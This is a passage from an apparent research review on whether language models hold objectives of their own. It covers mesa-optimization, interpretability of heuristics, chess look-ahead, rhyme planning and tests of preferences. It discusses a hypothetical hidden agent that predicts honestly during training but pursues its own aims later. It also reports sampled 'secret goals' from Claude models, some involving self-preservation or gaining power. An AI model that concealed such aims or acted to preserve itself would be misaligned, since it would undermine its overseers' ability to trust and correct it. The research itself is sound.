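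Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simpler than the characters it chooses among, and to have a goal that observers could easily guess from its training. They also expect its output always to sound like some character. They suggest that fine-tuning might create a router, but pretraining works against it, as the example of the porter and the guard shows. If a router gave the porter an initial weight of 0.8, the forecast for "open" would be 0.74 when the real frequency is 0.5. The average loss on the first word would rise from 1 bit to about 1.19 bits, so gradient descent would push the weight back towards 0.5. A base model selects characters, but pretraining rewards it for selecting them as often as the text warrants.

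The penalty also counts against an agent behind the characters if its aims change its predictions on the training text. Marks and colleagues mention, without discussing it, a more extreme view in which even a base model is an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends. Such an agent could predict honestly throughout pretraining and act on its aims only in a situation that pretraining never included, so good predictions can't rule it out.

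But this view predicts nothing until someone says what the agent wants or when it would act. Pretraining doesn't reward hidden aims, and any part of the network that served them would be unavailable for prediction. Marks and colleagues point out that networks can learn to pursue goals without any characters to copy, since randomly initialised networks have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples. But those networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for winning. The base model's roughly even odds in Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment also fit a neutral engine, though one test of preferences can't rule out every hidden aim.

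### Objections to the simulator view

A network may need machinery for optimising to predict people, because people make plans. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda wants a former coworker, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model wrote that David put his own ambitions first and gave her a lukewarm reference. To continue such stories well, a network has to work out which actions would serve a character's aims, and this might require searching through possible actions, as predicting a strong chess player's moves might. Marks and colleagues describe the ability to simulate characters with different goals and beliefs as a sort of "meta-agency".

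The objection shows that a base model might contain a search. Whether it does depends on how much the network relies on heuristics instead. But the objection doesn't show that the model has a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. David's ambition helps determine what he is likely to do, but the network also assigns some probability to his being generous. In the next story, the search would serve another character's ambition. So the search's criterion changes between stories and only partly determines the output.

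Andreas gives a reason to doubt that such searches run very deep. Standard planning algorithms often explore many branches and run for as long as they need. A network with a fixed number of layers can't do this in general when it computes one token, though a model can partly get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. A model that learned to plan for any goal a character might have would be more dangerous than one that only copies familiar behaviour, because a prompt or fine-tuning could supply a harmful goal and the model would pursue it competently.

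Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author may have chosen 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. Because the product comes first, a network that predicts the page from left to right has to factor it, which is harder. With much larger primes, a computer could still multiply them easily, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time.

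This is a good objection to taking the word "simulator" literally. A simulation of the page's author would multiply two numbers, while an ideal predictor would factor their product to predict them. Similarly, a physicist writing up an experiment copies down an instrument's reading, but a network would have to work out what the reading was. The simulator view is therefore safer as a description of the text that sampling produces than of what happens inside the network.

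Yudkowsky's argument also implies that training a network to imitate people doesn't limit it to their abilities. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar claim, that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities. But a system can have abilities without having a goal, as a program that factors large numbers does. A network that outperforms every writer in its training data might still use its abilities only to predict what they would write. If there is an agent behind the characters, it could have abilities that none of them display. That is a reason to look for such an agent, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

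A critic could also say that the simulator view just replaces many objectives with one, which is to do what the inferred character would do. This objective can be stated briefly, stays the same in every context, and correctly predicts that the same model will argue for both the general and the pacifist. It is also more informative than a reward copied from the model's behaviour, because an observer who knows how generals talk can use it to predict speeches the model hasn't written yet.

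Calling this an objective is harmless if the word means a behavioural objective. It describes many base-model outputs well, and it gives an observer reason to start by asking who the character is. But it ranks continuations only in relation to a given text. It favours "open" when the character is the porter and "shut" when it is the guard, without ranking an open door above a shut one or determining whether the porter should appear at all. Familiar arguments that an AI would resist being switched off, or would gather resources, assume that it prefers some outcomes to others. This objective provides no such preference unless the current character has one.

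Those arguments would apply if the network cared about how well it imitated its characters and tried to imitate them better. It might then favour characters who are easy to imitate, or end a scene early when a difficult one arrived. Pretraining on fixed documents doesn't reward this kind of steering towards predictable text. An observer could test for it by giving a base model scenes with one character who is easy to imitate and one who is hard, then comparing how often each leaves with how often such characters leave in similar human writing.

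## Heuristics and search inside trained networks

A search can produce the same text as a good set of rules, so prompts and outputs alone can't show which one a network uses. Researchers have therefore started to examine the network's computations. They have found rules of thumb for arithmetic, look-ahead in chess, rhymes chosen ahead of time, and a kind of curve fitting while a network reads its prompt. Such a finding is evidence of an objective only if it reveals a stored criterion that the network uses to rank options. The range of inputs the criterion covers also matters.

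### Why researchers expected search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave a quantitative reason to expect that training would produce search. They measured optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the possible policies. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning rules for each situation. It can also spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that supplies x bits of its own whenever the network runs. The tuning has to be divided among N situations, while the search works at full strength on whichever one comes up. Each situation therefore receives this much optimization:

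(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total as large as possible. Take P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, so that each bit of search costs ten bits of training:

| Kinds of situation (N) | No search (x = 0) | Half the budget on search (x = 50) | Whole budget on search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

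In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, search helps once the number of situations, N, exceeds 10, because each bit of search adds one bit to every situation and removes 10/N bits of tuning from each. They said the model makes many questionable assumptions, and several of these fit text badly, although the model seems to imply that a text predictor should end up searching because text is extremely varied.

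The least realistic assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. Recipes, contracts and love letters share spelling, grammar and many facts, so a rule learned from one helps with the others. Next-token loss also weights common situations more heavily than rare ones. If each bit of search takes ten bits of training, a bit of training used on a rule lowers the average loss more than one used on search whenever the rule applies to over a tenth of the text (treating bits of optimization as interchangeable, as the model does). Some rules for text are that broad, but most are narrower. Hubinger and colleagues also conceded that N depends on how finely one divides the environment.

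Search within a language model is also limited because the model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. In 2019, developers of many models used far more computation to train them than to run them. For these models, Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimization to happen during training and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They added that gradient descent, which moves in small steps, might never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

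A text predictor can do a lot of computation at run time without choosing between outcomes. For example, it can narrow down the next token by inferring who wrote the text and what the text is about. This inference supplies bits in the model's sense, but it doesn't give the network a criterion for how things should turn out. So the argument from diversity supports run-time computation more strongly than it supports objectives.

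### Arithmetic, Othello and orbits

Schoolchildren learn a method of subtraction that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four models pretrained on text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They did not fine-tune the models on arithmetic, and they used prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it had to produce the whole answer at once.

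Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that mattered by running it on one problem and replacing a single part's output with its output from a different problem. If the answer's probability changed, the part was involved. A small set of parts accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

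Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of tokens in that range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. No single pattern gives the answer, but the small increases add up. In a simplified version, one rule might raise the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so only 158 would get all three increases.

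Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% from 95% on problems that fitted the pattern, and fell less on other problems. Each problem matches several patterns, so the remaining rules could often still produce the answer. Switching off the neurons for many of a problem's patterns together reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies throughout training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, more general method.

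None of this involves ranking answers by a criterion. To solve 226 − 68, a search might check whether each candidate plus 68 makes 226, rejecting 157 and then trying 158. The neurons do no such checking. The problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a lack of relevant rules doesn't explain its mistakes. Instead, the rules gave the correct token slightly less total support.

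The result is limited because people defined the categories of pattern, and because a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to the column-by-column subtraction taught in school. Even that would not be a search, because it is a fixed procedure that compares no alternatives. Evidence against heuristics is therefore not necessarily evidence for an objective.

Nikankin and colleagues mention a similar finding from 2024, when another group of researchers concluded that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello was using many heuristics. Searching for a winning move doesn't help with this task, since a terrible move can still be legal.

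Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how Othello networks adapted to new tasks. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fitted the networks to small samples of these labels. A network that works from the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should be able to give different labels to different positions. Instead, the networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, which they had been trained to predict. Different positions can allow the same legal moves.

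The same researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the coordinates of simulated planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that Newtonian forces did not emerge even in a network of GPT-2's size trained on 20 billion tokens, and investigates why.

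The task may be part of the reason the network did not learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse, and the geometry of ellipses is enough to predict where it goes. The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted orbits this way before Newton explained them.

Neither the Othello networks nor the orbit network learned from ordinary text, and a law of gravity isn't a goal. Their results still matter here because they undermine the inference from broad success to a single compact mechanism. The orbit network did well everywhere it was trained to, but this didn't show that one such mechanism was responsible. The argument that a language model must have a single objective because it performs so well on so many subjects relies on the same inference.

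### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues thought that if a plain network without hand-written search could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) later tested this idea on the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Leela's network is a transformer that handles each square of the board as a language model handles a token. The study concentrated on tactical puzzles with one best line of play, which are hard to judge without considering later moves.

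"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that the network represented its own best future moves and used them to choose its current move. Altering the network's activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between squares, linked the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe of the network's activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

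*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed this up and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also processed several lines of play. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

A network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, the network's general tendencies in what to play, override the look-ahead. This is a real example of a search-like process that doesn't determine the output, which the definition of a mesa-objective excludes.

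The chess result is the closest of these findings to mesa-optimization, but it does not show that the network has a criterion for choosing between lines. A network could recognise a familiar three-move combination, as an experienced player does, and represent its last move without weighing it against anything. Cruz's evidence that the network considers several lines makes it less likely that recognition fully explains the result. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found a stored value for each line and changing one of those values made the network switch to a different line.

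If Leela does have such a criterion, the criterion is probably close to winning at chess, and it would apply from one game to the next. Jenner and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to look ahead without anyone designing it to. But Leela was trained on chess, so their result leaves open whether training a network to predict text would also lead it to look ahead.

### Planning a rhyme

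Rhyming verse is convenient for studying planning in language models, because an observer can roughly predict how a line should end from the end of the previous one. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fine-tuned assistant, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an auxiliary network to break Claude's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the end.

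In a sample of 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. But Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that planning requires a representation of a future word that causes the model both to produce that word and to write a lead-in that suits it. They call the first forward planning and the second backward planning. Being able to read the future word off the model's internals isn't enough. A probe could predict the later outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6, but the program isn't planning.

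Their simplest test used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". They tested fine-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". When models got these cases wrong, multiplying the features for the planned word by five made "an" much more likely. The features made almost no difference where "a" was correct, which suggests that "a" is the default and that the planned word matters mainly for exceptions.

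Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning when models wrote couplets. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time. They could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosting those for the new one. But the words the models then wrote before the rhyme were no more likely to lead to the new rhyme than the original words were. The ending mostly had little effect on how the models wrote the rest of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line break made the models attend to the first line and retrieve its sound. This looks more like following a rule than working backwards from a goal.

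Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about planning. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, both base and fine-tuned, and found some evidence of planning even in the smallest, though it was stronger in larger and fine-tuned models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 85 opening lines with one rhyme and did the same for another rhyme. They then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the model's activity at a single token of a new poem. Without steering, Google's Gemma2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

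Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Their disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen probably comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues showed that a second line carries some hint of its ending, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new lead-in had an advantage over the old one while the steering was still on. A line about stars hints at "night" even if the model didn't plan that ending, so subject matter could explain the hint. Maar and colleagues got similar results for steered lines, which weakens that explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because an average over lines ending in "night" and "light" may also carry some of their subject matter.

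Jacopin's results are the strongest evidence against planning in small base models. He tested four, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. When he injected a word at the line break, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. He then replaced a model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. He thinks this limits how far the Claude result generalises but does not refute it.

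Much of the difference comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model tested clearly held extra information about the rhyme at the line break. Smaller models seem to leave the information at the rhyming word and retrieve it from there.

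Nobody has found a general planner behind these cases. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions used different circuits. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which uses "prolepsis" to mean early, irrevocable commitment, found dedicated rhyme features in small models but no comparable clusters for code or cooking. It attributes the rhyme features to the large amount of poetry on the web, and warns that models might plan in other subjects by less visible means. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as "piecemeal", with models learning each kind separately when it is common enough and lowers the loss enough to be worthwhile.

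The rhyme experiments also fit a network that only predicts. A human poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" chooses earlier words to lead up to it, so predicting the ending helps a network predict those words. Suppose the network gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.4. If poets planning to end with "rabbit" write "like" next half the time, and poets planning to end with "habit" write it a tenth of the time, the network should give "like" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Suppressing "rabbit" leaves only "habit", which lowers the probability of "like" to 0.1. The middle of the line therefore changes, just as it would if the network itself were aiming to end with "rabbit".

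If the planned word counts as a goal, it lasts only one line, and the model plans a new word for the next couplet. None of the experiments identified a step that compared candidate endings by a lasting standard. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may give models little pressure to plan, because the training program supplies the correct next token even after a bad prediction. They expect more pressure from reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where the model has to continue from the tokens it has already produced. This difference is a reason not to treat planning in Claude as evidence about base models.

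### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next one. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent within their computation, on a small temporary model built from the prompt.

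A small case shows how this could work. A prompt pairs the input 1 with the output 3 and the input 2 with the output 6, then gives the input 4. The temporary model is y = wx, with w starting at 0, and half its squared error on the examples is:

½[(w − 3)² + (2w − 6)²]

At w = 0, the slope of this error is −(3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = −15. One step of gradient descent at a rate of 0.2 moves w to 3, so the prediction for 4 is 12. The same prediction can be written as a sum over the examples:

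0.2 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 12

This sum weights each example's output by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention layer computes sums of this form, so one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues reported that trained networks used this construction. However, they studied networks made only of simplified attention layers and expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

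A follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), extended the hypothesis to next-token prediction. It proposed that as each token arrives, the network adjusts the parameters of a temporary model to reduce its error on the sequence so far, then uses that model to predict the next token. The paper called this mesa-optimization, a term borrowed from Hubinger and colleagues.

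*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, judged the evidence "overwhelming" that transformers can solve simple supervised learning tasks this way. It found very little investigation of more complex tasks. It called for experiments that better reflect the structure of real language, and for better methods of distinguishing this kind of optimization from other forms of in-context learning. The example of the porter and the guard illustrates one of those other forms. A network that updates the odds on who is speaking also learns from its prompt, but it can do so with Bayes' rule instead of gradient descent.

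Some contributors to AI safety forums go much further and claim that every large language model since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimizer, because they all learn from their prompts. If the gradient-descent account is right, this claim has some merit, because the options would be possible values of w and the criterion would be error on the examples. That criterion is easier to identify than the ones in the chess or rhyme results.

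But this criterion comes from the prompt and disappears with it. The examples above favour w = 3, and another prompt might favour w = −7. The general rule, to reduce error on the text so far, is the same every time, but it ranks explanations of the text, not outcomes. A statistician who fits a line to a company's sales figures prefers lines that match the data, but she doesn't necessarily want sales to rise. The rule also doesn't choose the language model's output directly, as a mesa-objective would, because the output is whatever the fitted model predicts.

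It is doubtful that the simplest version even stores a criterion. In the example, the layer adds up two weighted outputs and never calculates an error. "One step of gradient descent" and "a weighted sum of the examples' outputs" describe the same arithmetic, but only the first sounds like optimization. There would be a better case for calling the process a search if it took many steps, each correcting the last. Even then, there would be no reason to expect the model to resist being switched off or to pursue anything after the prompt ends.

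### Heuristics and characters together

A network can be a collection of heuristics and also simulate characters, because heuristics describe how it computes its probabilities and characters describe the text that results. Suppose a base model continues the homework of a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, and so writes 242 for 226 − 68. To predict that answer, the network needs evidence of this mistake in the pupil's earlier answers and rules for producing the digits. It is then correct to say both that the network is simulating a confused pupil and that its neurons are combining rules of thumb.

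A model's output is usually easier to predict from the character it is writing as than from its heuristics, because nobody can trace thousands of neurons for every sentence. Predictions based on the character fail when the text requires something the heuristics don't cover. A model continuing an accountant's report may get a nine-digit subtraction wrong in a way no accountant would, because its arithmetic heuristics cover only shorter numbers. The character makes it possible to predict that the report is likely to include a subtraction, but whether the answer is correct depends on the heuristics.

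The network and the character it writes can also differ in whether they plan. A scheming courtier in a story may seem to plan several steps ahead when the network has only learned how court intrigues usually go. A network might also look ahead to predict a poet's next word even if the poem's narrator isn't planning anything. A purposeful character is therefore weak evidence of search in the network, and researchers who do find search don't know from that alone whose purpose it serves.

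Researchers could test how a base model's heuristics relate to the characters it writes as by switching off its arithmetic neurons while it writes as an accountant, a physicist and a schoolchild. If all three characters lost the ability to subtract but kept their manner and aims, they would be sharing one set of rules. If only one lost it, the network would be storing at least some skills separately for each kind of writer.

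## Tests for stable preferences in base and fine-tuned models

To test whether a network has preferences of its own, researchers can look for a preference that stays the same when the speaker, format and subject of the text change. A character's preference should disappear with the character, while one that belongs to the network should push the text in the same direction whether the model is continuing a soldier's diary, a recipe or a log of machine readings.

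Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version shows what pretraining alone produces. The two share their pretraining, so a preference that only the fine-tuned version has depends on fine-tuning. Of the experiments below, only the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues included this comparison.

### A coin that lands the Assistant's way

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers to flip a coin and set one of two tasks depending on the result, which nobody in the text is supposed to control. In their example, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to do as much harm as possible by poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model supplies the next word.

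Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the missing word as "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Anthropic's earlier analysis had placed the dice problem among the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. Fine-tuning had trained the model to write the Assistant's replies, but the missing word was the user's, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected text outside its own replies.

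Marks and colleagues repeated the test with five preferred and five dispreferred tasks. They used each of the 25 possible pairs twice, with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 prompts. Without the swap, a bias toward the word "heads" could look like a preference for a task. With probabilities normalized over heads and tails, Sonnet 4.5 gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability than the alternative, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

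The lean therefore comes from fine-tuning, but Marks and colleagues allow three explanations for it. The network may have acquired its own preferences, similar to the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations in which things generally go as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, perhaps including every other character, in which case all the goals could still belong to characters.

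An experimenter could narrow these down by replacing the user with an automatic log of random numbers. A log has no personality, so a lean in its numbers would be hard to explain by traits leaking into a speaker. Pairing two harmless tasks that the model ranks differently would also help, because in the published example a general aversion to harmful text would favour the dice problem even if the model did not rank tasks at all.

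Another observation by Marks and colleagues suggests that such an aversion exists. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document that promised instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in it, and the model changed the subject every time.

Marks and colleagues say that fine-tuned models typically show no more sign of coherent goals outside chat than base models do. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and continued with the file's technical settings. This pattern is evidence against a strong agent behind the characters, since such an agent would have no obvious reason to stop pursuing its aims without chat formatting. It is weaker evidence against an agent that acts only in rare situations.

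Marks and colleagues also review studies that compare the internals of base and fine-tuned models. Features found in a base model mostly carry over to its fine-tuned version. Minder and colleagues, in one of the cited studies, found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model. The new features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate speakers in a chat. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of fine-tuned models that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent human characters who resembled the Assistant.

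These findings fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects among characters the network already had. But even a small share of new features could have a large effect, and Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch. They also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

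### A hundred secret goals

Sometimes a model appears to confess to a goal. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", then gave a normal answer. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that fine-tuning encouraged this goal, and suggest that the network produced a secret that suited an AI character.

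One completion can't show whether a goal is stable, so a reader of their essay used the same opening to generate 100 completions from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Paperclips appeared in 13% of the Opus 4 completions and 18% of the Opus 4.5 ones. Between 10% and 20% of the goals involved self-preservation or gaining power, depending on how one counts. Others were silly, such as saying "potato" or "boink". In four completions, Opus 4's goal was to say some version of "I hate you", but it used the phrase in only one of them.

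The models also differed in how often they took the goal back, for instance by noting that there was no such instruction. The reader had another Claude model count these retractions, and it found them in 4% of Opus 4's completions and 58% of Opus 4.5's.

Shanahan and colleagues test for made-up answers by generating the answer many times and seeing how much it varies. By this test, the goals in these samples look fairly clearly made up. The opening states that a secret goal exists, so any sensible continuation has to name one, and the models named many. The samples are poor evidence for any of these goals. They are also poor evidence that no hidden goal exists, because a model concealing one would have no reason to name it when prompted like this. All the samples came from fine-tuned models. Sampling base models with the same opening would show how much of the mixture of goals comes from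 stories about AI in the pretraining data.

### Rankings fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that assistants have something much more systematic than improvised goals. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always averaged over both orders of the options.

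They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain all of a model's choices. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict held-out choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

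More capable models had more coherent preferences. One measure is how often a model chooses in a circle, preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Someone who answered by tossing coins would do this with a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight patterns are circles. The largest models did it with less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from larger models' activations. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

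Some of the fitted values are disturbing. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny this preference if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the forced choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depend on trivial details of the question. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long programming tasks. The resulting rankings correlated strongly across all these versions.

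The order of the options mattered when preferences were weak. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and show that utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of picking one letter. The broad ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any close comparison. The exchange rates between lives depend on close comparisons, because they estimate where two options become equal, and such a habit has the most influence there.

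Even a stable ranking could belong to the Assistant character rather than to the network. Mazeika and colleagues' results give a reason to think so. They had a model answer as various American politicians, and changing the name in the prompt could produce a very different ranking. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. We would expect coherent answers under the default prompt if the network consistently plays one character with settled tastes.

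The rankings are also easy to retrain. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta assistant, on about 10,000 questions so that its answers matched the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This makes it hard to treat the original preferences as a fixed objective left by pretraining, though it doesn't show that they were superficial, since training can also change deep features of a network.

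Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models. They found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Testing base models would check this directly, but the experimenter would have to decide who is answering. A base model given the question "which would you prefer?" has to infer a respondent, and a prompt written as a survey of pensioners might produce quite different utilities from one written as a forum for teenagers. Any preferences that stayed the same across all such changes of respondent would be much better candidates for preferences of the network.

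### Working towards a goal in the prompt

A model can also be more or less diligent in pursuing a goal that someone else gives it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this from ability, which earlier measures such as MEG do not do. They compare how well a model performs with how well it could have performed by making full use of its abilities:

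goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, a model with its abilities could average 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that is bad at stacking can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its abilities allow.

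Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities by testing each part of the task separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block was off by about 10%, and the model could reduce the error by measuring again. They recorded how accurately the model estimated heights when that was the whole task, then simulated the towers that an agent with that accuracy would build.

The study tested eight chat models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take several measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so diligence seems to be a fairly general trait of each model. An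 encouraging prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues say they measured only goals given in the prompt. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A low score could therefore mean that a model has no objective or that it has a different one, and a high score may mean only that the model plays an obedient assistant well. Everitt and colleagues use "base models" to mean the chat models that their agents run on, so their results don't cover models that have had only pretraining.

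Arghal and colleagues did find a goal-like tendency that competed with the prompt. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fine-tuned reasoning model from OpenAI, to reach a particular square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the square in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

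They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The attraction to keys is a sort of preference that wasn't in the instructions, but a heuristic as simple as "go to keys" would explain it. Pretraining text contains plenty of games in which keys matter, so a base model might well behave the same way, but they didn't test one.

The model's activations help explain its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from them, and it labelled roughly 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Many mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal, and a purely behavioural test would miss this. After the model had reasoned about its move, a decoder could read its next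 action from the activations 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

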